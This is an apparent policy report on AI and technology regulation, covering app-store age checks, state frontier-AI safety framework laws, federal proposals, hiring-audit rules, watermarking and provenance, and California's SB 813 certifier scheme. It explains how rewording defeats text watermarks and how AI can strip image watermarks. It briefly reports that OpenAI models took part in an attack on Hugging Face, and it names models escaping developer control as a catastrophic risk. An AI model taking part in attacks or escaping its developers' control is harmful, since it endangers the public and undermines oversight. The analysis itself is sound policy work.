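Under these laws, a fourteen-year-old who opens an app store account must show her age, for example through an identity document or a biometric scan. The store places her in the bracket for ages 13 to 15 and links her account to a parent's. When she tries to download Instagram, the store asks the parent for permission. It then tells Meta, which owns Instagram, her age bracket and whether the parent agreed. If Meta later makes a major change to the app, such as collecting new kinds of data, the store must notify the parent and ask again.

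Apple and Google would therefore have to build and run the age-checking system, and parents could sue them if it failed. Meta would receive each child's age bracket. The drawback for Meta is that it could then hardly claim not to know that the user is a child. In Texas, parents can sue app developers as well as stores.

Meta, Snap and X backed the App Store Accountability Act, which would apply a similar system nationwide, Axios reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said app stores should be responsible for verifying age. In a joint statement on Utah's bill, the three companies argued that parents wanted one place to verify age for every app. Google's public policy director, Kareem Ghanem, called some of the bills "a cynical attempt by social media" to leave all the responsibility to app stores. Apple said the Texas bill threatened everyone's privacy.

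Checking a child's age once is easier for a parent than checking it in thirty apps. But an app store that reports ages to every developer also sends them to developers that don't need them, such as the maker of a torch app.

Google's own proposal would have changed who bears the burden. Stores would still verify ages, but they would share the information only with developers whose apps "may be risky for minors", and only if the user or a parent agreed, according to LexisNexis (2025). Google also proposed banning personalised advertising to minors, which would have put new limits on social media companies.

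California chose a lighter system, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in October 2025. When someone sets up a device, the operating system asks for the user's age or date of birth and passes the answer to apps. Nobody checks whether the answer is true. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $7,500 for each child affected by an intentional violation. Google praised this approach but opposed Utah's and Texas's. Meta supported all three, each of which requires someone other than Meta to ask for the user's age.

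Meta's public support is good evidence that the bills suit the company, but it doesn't show that Meta wrote them or paid for the campaign behind them. Establishing that would take drafts, correspondence or funding records. The near-identical requirements in Utah and Texas suggest a shared text, but one legislature may have copied the other.

These laws come closer to hard-coding than the exemptions do. Utah and Texas let an app store use any commercially reasonable method to check ages, but the check must happen at the store. If a social network invented a more accurate and more private way to recognise children, Apple and Google would still have to verify the age of every customer. California fixes the method as well, by requiring a question about age at setup, which a child can easily answer falsely.

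## AI developers' own safety frameworks as the legal standard

Laws on the most capable AI models require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, unlike the laws Meta backed, which require other companies to check ages. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for AI developers since September 2025. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be, so a developer's legal duties depend largely on what it has promised.

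### What a framework contains

A frontier safety framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, safeguards to add if a model has them, and conditions for releasing it. Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To test a new model, its framework might require two groups of biology students to plan the work, one using the chatbot and the other only a search engine. Experts would score the plans, and the model would reach the framework's threshold if the chatbot group scored at least twice as high. The developer would then have to add filters that block questions about making such viruses and tighten security against theft of the model. It could release the model only after outside testers had spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past the filters.

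Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its safety levels, modeled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, require stricter safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical risk in areas such as cyberattacks. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a similar set of promises, date from the same month. Twenty leading AI companies have signed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws, bills and voluntary commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS. All of these promises were voluntary, and a company that broke them risked mainly its reputation.

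### How the frameworks became law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, went much further than the companies' documents. Among other things, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced the more modest SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

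California's legislature credited the companies with the idea of safety frameworks. Its findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but add that not all developers were reporting enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The New York State Legislature repeated this passage almost word for word in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

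All three laws define a *frontier developer* as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a *large* frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must have a framework. The framework must deal with *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

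| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the developer must write | How it approaches ten topics | "In detail", how it handles the same ten topics | How it approaches the same ten topics |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
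| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as using "the same core regulatory template".

### What the laws fix and what they leave open

The ten topics include which safeguards the developer applies and how it sets thresholds, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review its framework every year and, with each new model, publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

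The developer decides what to promise on each topic. A competitor of the company in the virus example could set its threshold at ten times the search-engine group's score, test just five students, and rely on a warning message as its only safeguard. If the competitor's framework covered all ten topics and the competitor followed it, it would probably comply with the California law. In New York, the competitor would have to describe the five-student test more fully but could still use it.

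The laws also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing and does 150 has broken its own framework, which all three laws treat as a violation. If it had promised only "appropriate" outside testing, a violation would be much harder to catch. New York requires frameworks to be detailed, which should help, depending on how much detail the state insists on.

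A developer can also change its promises, but it must publish any important change, with a justification, within thirty days. If a company's new model crosses a threshold, this wording seems to let the company raise the threshold, release the model, and explain the change up to a month later. Outsiders might notice, because the report that accompanies the model would have to summarise the test results, but nothing in the laws clearly forbids raising the threshold in this way.

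The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has kept its promises. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and can't be paid according to the result. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the audit covers procedure and "not whether the models are safe". An auditor would check that the 200 hours of testing took place, but wouldn't have to judge whether 200 hours was enough.

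### The companies' part in the three laws

There is little evidence that AI companies wrote these laws. The California Legislature, whose bill analyses name outside sponsors, listed three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Anthropic offered legislators a template, its Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS notes that the company published it while states were debating the main bills, and recommended it for use at the federal, state or international level. The template and SB 53 share a core requirement that large developers publish their safety practices. But legislators evidently did not just copy the template, since CSIS found no security measures in it, while SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect their models from theft.

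The industry's influence shows more clearly in what legislators removed. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. A similar requirement in New York's bill met fierce opposition and was also removed. New York then cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that the state had scaled back the bill after pressure from the technology industry. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

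OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have given companies more in return for their documents. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, 2026). This is a *safe harbour*, legal protection for a firm that follows a specified practice. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people (Fortune, 2026). In the virus example, the company with the five-student test could have used its weak protocol as a defence in court if it had been careless but not reckless. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 315, the law Illinois enacted that July, gives no such protection and leaves people's other legal rights intact.

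Since then OpenAI has urged more states to copy the existing laws. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) for state laws that "mirror one another" and so create a national standard without Congress. He warned that extra provisions could lead to "policy creep". Newsom had already called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company that likes an enacted law can recommend it instead of circulating a model bill. The technology trade group CCIA took this approach with Nebraska's chatbot law.

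### Three proposals for a federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation. All three plans would have developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but they differ on who should check the developers and what should happen when a model looks dangerous.

OpenAI would build on the three state laws and then have Congress override state rules on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

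Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed this plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026). She pointed out that the rule on deadlines makes the evaluation weakest when the agency is busiest. A small change could fix this by having a missed deadline delay the release for a limited period instead of allowing it automatically. Khan also warned that if Congress cancelled state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither state law nor federal testing would protect the public for a time.

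Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a new private regulator, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Google compares it to FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The regulator could pay market salaries and so hire people who understand frontier models. At first, auditors would check only whether developers had followed their own frameworks. Later they would check models against common technical standards.

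Google's plan would make audits less public than Illinois does. Developers could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, and the final report would go to the regulator in confidence. The regulator's board would include both industry representatives and independent directors. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) argued that such a body would need a board majority representing the public interest, funding required by law, and public summaries of its audits.

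Anthropic's plan goes furthest in letting outsiders judge a developer's conclusions. An independent evaluator would examine the company's models and its unredacted risk report, then publish a review stating whether it disagreed about the level of risk. Anthropic (2026) also describes ways a government agency could block or restrict dangerous models. In one version, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and might have to persuade a court first. Federal law would override state law only narrowly, and complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic's plan allows 15 days for incident reports, while New York's and Illinois's laws allow 72 hours.

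### Whether the laws favour large developers

Critics often accuse companies that ask for regulation of wanting to burden smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would draw the same accusation again. The worry is reasonable in principle. If writing a framework, testing models and hiring auditors cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a company with $20 million would spend a quarter.

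But the state laws exempt the company with $20 million from all these duties. If it trained a frontier model, it would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of these requirements would apply if it only built an app on another developer's model.

A growing company takes on new duties when it passes $500 million, and a small laboratory owned by a large retailer would count as large from the start. Khan compared the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's federal plan to a "tollbooth" on the way into the frontier market. A company of that size seems able to afford the cost of complying with the state laws. Khan's criticism is stronger against a federal system that makes a newcomer wait for an evaluation before it can release anything, or that puts it under a regulator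 whose board includes its largest competitors.

Under the revenue threshold, a laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and spent it all on training before it had anything to sell could own one of the most dangerous models in the world without having to write a framework. New York's original bill defined large developers by the computing they used, but legislators switched to California's revenue test when they amended it. Anthropic's plan would close this gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover frontier developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, regardless of revenue.

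### Whether the laws bind anyone

Other critics think the laws require too little. ARI considers them a necessary step but objects that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. It argues that "there are no standards" where companies define safety on their own terms. Khan similarly objected that under OpenAI's plan, a developer would write both the framework and the report on its models, and decide what to withhold from each.

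The laws do bind a developer that has made specific promises. Before SB 53, a company could quietly skip a test it had promised. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and misleading the public about compliance is a separate violation. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report either one. Still, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and only the attorney general can bring a case. Anthropic's plan would make penalties grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

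Legislators also had a reason not to set the thresholds themselves. According to Khan, there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the main risks, including loss of control. A legislature that chose a test in 2025 might have chosen a bad one. The state laws are an example of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, as is a rule that each building owner must write and follow a fire plan. Such a rule makes sense when the people running the building know more about it than the inspector does, but someone still has to check whether the plan would work.

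ARI would have only the federal government judge whether developers' safety frameworks were good enough. A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, update them regularly, and never let them fall below the level of safety already reached. Private auditors might eventually help check whether developers followed their frameworks. This approach would address the problem in the five-student test, but the government would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire the expert staff it needs.

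The European Union asks more of developers than the American states do. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories still write their own frameworks, but METR notes that they must explain to the EU's AI Office why each new model's remaining risks are acceptable. They should also generally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. An EU official could therefore challenge the five-student test, while the California law gives no official clear authority to reject it.

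### Whether this counts as hard-coding

None of the three state laws requires a specific safety technique. If the company in the virus example found something better than filters, it could update its framework and switch the same day, but an Oregon company that found something better than a reminder every three hours would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

The laws do fix the type of document and some of the thinking behind it, because every framework must explain how the developer uses capability thresholds. If researchers concluded that capability tests were unreliable, or found a way to make models safe regardless of their capabilities, developers would still have to write about thresholds. That would waste some staff time, but it would not stop anyone from using the better approach.

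The list of risks may become outdated sooner. By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal rules to cover AI that speeds up AI research, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention separately. California's Department of Technology must suggest yearly updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it does not have to review the list of risks. Officials in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws. In all three states, a developer can add a risk to its own framework at any time, but only the legislature can require every developer to add it.

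### Whether frameworks reduce risk

The evidence that frameworks make AI safer is mostly indirect. California's legislators called them a best practice but cited no measured reduction in risk, and their stated aim was "to create more transparency". Publishing frameworks lets outsiders compare companies' thresholds and notice when a company weakens its rules. It may also make companies more careful about what they promise, for better or worse.

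Results will be hard to measure. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's framework duties have not begun. Incidents that kill more than 50 people are also so rare that several years without one would prove little. Anthropic calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" and admits it is more confident in some parts of its plan than others.

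Reports of smaller failures could provide better evidence, because researchers could check whether developers with stricter frameworks had fewer incidents. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires the office to combine the reports and remove the developers' names, so researchers won't be able to make that comparison from the summaries alone.

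## Standards, audits and private certifiers named in AI law

California and New York let AI developers judge their own safety plans, and Illinois will have an auditor check mainly whether developers kept their promises. Other AI laws rely on outsiders from the start, requiring a company to follow a standard that a private body wrote, as in incorporation by reference, or to hire someone to check its product.

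An AI law can favour a method or a firm without naming a product. A law that requires yearly audits brings customers to every auditor. If it also fixes what the audit measures, it helps companies whose products already do well on that measure. If only approved auditors may do the work, whoever sets the conditions for approval decides which methods are accepted.

### Hiring audits in New York City

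In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which bans employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. It was one of the first laws in the world to require such an audit, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

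The city's rules require the auditor to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ applicants from that group

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Here is how that works for three groups of applicants to one employer:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
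|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic men | 50 | 14 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

The *four-fifths rule*, from federal guidelines issued in 1978, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the 0.70 for Black women would worry the employer's lawyers. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, instead described the bill as banning tools unless an audit could show that they wouldn't discriminate.

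The ratio can't show whether a tool picks good workers either. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability. An early draft of the law was broader. Under it, auditors would have assessed whether a tool was likely to comply with the city's whole ban on job discrimination, which includes age, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*. Maurer (2020) reported in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* that the draft also required vendors to provide the audits before selling their tools.

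### What pymetrics did

Pymetrics, a New York company, sold software that assessed job applicants through computer games. Allwork.Space's *New York City Proposal Targets AI Hiring Software Bias* (2021) reported that the company "lobbied for the new bill". Its chief executive, Frida Polli, argued publicly that hiring technology needed more transparency. Crowell & Moring named pymetrics' software as a product the draft law would cover, so the company was asking the city to regulate its own product.

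Pymetrics also had reason to expect good results. It already tested its models against the four-fifths rule before customers used them, and it had funded an outside audit of that process by researchers at Northeastern University. A competitor that had never measured its selection rates would have had more work to do. But the rule is decades older than pymetrics, and any vendor can measure the ratio, so the law did not set a criterion that only one supplier could meet. Pymetrics' lobbying for the bill is also not evidence that the company wrote it.

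California's SB 1241, which failed in 2020, would have required courts to presume that a hiring decision was not discriminatory if the employer used a job-related test that met several conditions. One condition was that the technology had been tested beforehand and led to more hiring from a protected group than before. That suited pymetrics, which sold pretested software and advertised more diverse hiring. The close fit is a reason to ask what part pymetrics played in the bill, but it doesn't establish the company's role.

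### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only where a tool plays a predominant role in the decision (Fisher Phillips, *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*). An employer can decide that its managers have the larger role and publish nothing, as it could under Workday's "controlling factor" wording.

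The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that New York City's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

Business groups and the New York Civil Liberties Union both tried to change the rules before enforcement began in July 2023. The business groups lobbied to weaken them, according to Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*. The Civil Liberties Union wanted them stronger, as Schwarz told the city in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*. Because there have been few audits, the law has probably created less business for auditors than its text suggests, and there is little public evidence on whether audits make hiring fairer.

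### Signed metadata

Laws on AI-generated pictures, video and sound raise a different problem. A mark on such content is useful only if other people's software can read it, which creates pressure to agree on one standard. The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded in 2021. Google and OpenAI later joined its steering committee.

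An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record to each picture, with details such as which program made it and when. The generator also adds a *hash*, a short code computed from the picture, and signs the record with a secret digital key. A newspaper that receives the picture can use a matching public key to check who signed the record, and recalculate the hash to see whether anyone has changed the picture since.

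Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many websites discard metadata when users upload a file. A picture without a record may be a real photograph or an AI-generated image whose record was removed. The signature also proves only who signed. In 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificates.

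### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Image watermarks make tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern that a detector recognises. For text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method whose arithmetic is easy to follow. Before the model picks each word, the program uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, and then nudges the model towards green words. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The detector recreates the lists and counts the green words:

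z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is one half, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance. A text with 130 has a z of about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would score that high. But if someone rewords half of it, the count falls to about 115 and z to 2.1. About one ordinary text in fifty would score that high, so a teacher who accused a pupil on that evidence would often be wrong.

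Image watermarks have a similar weakness. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed them by adding noise to pictures and having another AI model restore them. A detector also generally finds only the watermark its maker designed it for. Google's SynthID detector won't recognise a competitor's watermark, for example, so a law that required SynthID would make everyone dependent on Google.

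### What California and the EU require

Neither California nor the EU has written one firm's method of marking AI-generated content into law. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, has required hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio since August 2, 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must comply, but they may use signed metadata, a watermark or another method, as long as the disclosure is consistent with widely accepted industry standards. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and the time of creation, and as far as technically feasible it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The company must also offer a free tool that detects it.

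A 2025 amendment comes closer to favouring C2PA. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for origin data that follows "widely adopted" specifications from an established standards body. The amendment doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA fits the description better than any rival. A new and better specification would not qualify until many companies had adopted it, and companies have less reason to adopt it while platforms don't have to look for it. The thirty-state rule in Kansas had the same flaw, though in this case any company can build products to the C2PA specification.

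The EU's AI Act sets something close to a performance standard by requiring machine-readable marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The first draft of the EU's labelling code, which companies can sign to show that they comply, was more specific. Signatories were to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. The draft named these two techniques but no company's version of them. A mistake in the code would also do less damage than one in a statute, because the code is voluntary and easier to revise.

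### Protection for following a recognised framework

A safe harbour can make it hard for companies to refuse a voluntary standard. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, gave a company a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with two documents or an equivalent. These were the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A 2025 Texas law gives a similar defence to companies that discover a violation themselves, for example through an internal review, and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

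Both laws refer to the latest version, so a company doesn't have to follow an outdated edition, and both accept alternatives. They favour a general way of managing risk, in which a company assigns responsibility, identifies possible harms, measures them and acts on the results, but they don't require any particular test.

NIST publishes its framework for free and does not certify anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells copies of its standard but leaves certification to private firms, such as BSI and Schellman. A bank that wants a certificate pays one of these firms to examine its policies and records. Neither state law requires the certificate, but it is useful evidence if the bank needs the defence, so the laws help create demand for certification. The certificate covers how the bank manages AI, so a certified bank can still use a chatbot that gives bad advice.

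Software companies generally like this approach. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Workday, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, supports requiring risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk AI. It suggests NIST's framework as one way to comply, and opposes building new laws around outside audits. Workday's model bill also relied on impact assessments.

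### Who writes Europe's standards

In Europe, companies can help write the standards that will later protect them. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, does most of the writing. A company that follows a finished standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. For example, the act might require a hiring tool's training data to be suitable, and the committee would decide which checks are enough.

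National standards bodies send experts to the committee. They are mostly unpaid for this work, which favours employers that can spare staff for years of meetings. *Bias Baked In*, a 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

Those figures show who has the most participants, but not who wrote which clause. The national bodies cast the formal votes, and competing companies have reason to object to a draft that fits only one of them. The standard is more likely to suit all the large companies and burden everyone else than to require a single firm's product. The committee also works slowly. It missed its original 2025 deadline, which left companies without the detailed guidance they expected.

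### Fathom's licensed certifiers

Fathom, a California nonprofit, wants governments to license competing private certifiers. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, according to its paper *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*. Fathom credits the licensing idea partly to *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who is now a senior adviser to Fathom, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

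The government would choose a goal, such as keeping chatbots from encouraging children to hurt themselves. It would license *independent verification organisations*, each of which would decide how to test for that goal. A developer could choose one of them and receive a certificate if its chatbot passed. As an incentive, the state could give certified companies some protection from lawsuits.

Fathom argues that legislatures are too slow to regulate AI directly, so its proposal lets certifiers choose the tests instead of fixing them in statute. A certifier that found a better test could start using it the next day, and competition would reward certifiers for finding better and cheaper ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, as warning that technical requirements in a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation".

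Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories as its example, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Fire insurers originally backed that laboratory and wanted strict tests because they lost money when buildings burned down. A developer that pays for its own certificate may instead prefer easy tests.

### The first version of SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced Fathom's proposal in California as SB 813. Under the first version, developers of certified AI products and the companies that used them would have had a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage unless they had acted intentionally, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the committee staff's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian,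 the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

Fathom also had an interest in the bill. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. A group of opponents doubted that anyone in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the conditions. If they were right, the bill came close to limiting certification to a single supplier, and the attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier. Fathom is a nonprofit and has no shareholders, but a nonprofit can still want fees and influence.

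The committee also noted that each applicant would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and that competition for customers would have tempted certifiers to lower their standards. For example, one certifier might charge $300,000 for 200 hours of testing and another $80,000 for 50 hours. If both certificates gave the same protection in court, a developer that cared only about lawsuits would choose the cheaper one.

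Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the state would take away a certifier's licence if its tests didn't work. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", in the words of a Fathom statement on a later federal bill. This could work for common harms, because a state could count complaints about the chatbots each certifier approved. But for a disaster that might happen once in twenty years, a lenient certifier could keep its licence and customers for many years before the disaster showed that its tests didn't work.

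McNerney agreed to weaken the protection in April 2025, and the final law weakened it further:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate is a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which evidence can overcome |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

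The final wording is close to what opponents had asked for. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, and that courts should be free to reject weak ones.

### The same definitions in other states

Fathom promoted the idea beyond California. Legislators had introduced its certification proposal in at least four states, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* defines a "deployer" as someone who "implements, integrates, or makes operational" an AI model or application. Bills in the Minnesota Legislature and the Virginia General Assembly use the same phrase, with almost identical wording around it. This shared wording and Fathom's open campaign are good evidence of a model bill, though the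 definitions alone don't favour any particular certifier.

Legislatures were more willing to study the idea than to adopt all of it. Virginia turned its bill into an order to study whether such a system would be feasible, with the study due by November 1, 2026, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot programme championed by Senator Maroney, who had earlier considered Workday's proposals.

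### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating verifiers. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. The law doesn't fix a safety method, because applicants for designation propose their own tests and measurements and the agency must regularly review its criteria. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors are likely to notice if a criterion favours one of them, but they are less likely to object if it suits them all.

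Last-minute amendments had removed a state commission that would have written safety standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. It argued that AI auditing was too new for the state to designate auditors, and that doing so could favour particular methods too early. It also expected companies to buy audits they didn't need because they feared how a missing audit would look in court. OpenAI, a member of the group, supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

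A companion law, AB 1405, has more force than SB 813, which gives verifiers a mark of approval. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

### Who pays the verifier

SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it examines market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest arrangement, in which a developer pays only if it passes, but a verifier may still worry that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract.

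Verifiers can depend on developers for access to models as well as for fees. OpenAI's models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR's investigation of the attack used about $400,000 worth of access to a model from the same family, and OpenAI provided that access free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The free access doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and METR might not have been able to afford the investigation without it. But few organisations could pay that much themselves, and SB 813 doesn't require developers to give verifiers access. Public or pooled funding, which Anthropic has proposed, would reduce this dependence.

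### The position in late 2026

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom praised the law in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order speeds up the law's timetable, according to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, which also announced Hadfield's appointment to a group of AI experts in California. Her knowledge is an obvious reason to choose her, but the state should ask her to stand aside if Fathom applies to become a verifier. By December, Newsom was planning another order on AI safety, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*.

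Proposals in Congress go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would license competing verifiers to judge whether developers adequately limit catastrophic risk, but would not specify a test in the statute. A discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Under the draft, a developer would have to choose from the government's list even if it distrusted every verifier on it, whereas in California it can decline to hire one.

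## When a safety method is unproven, and what fixing it in law costs

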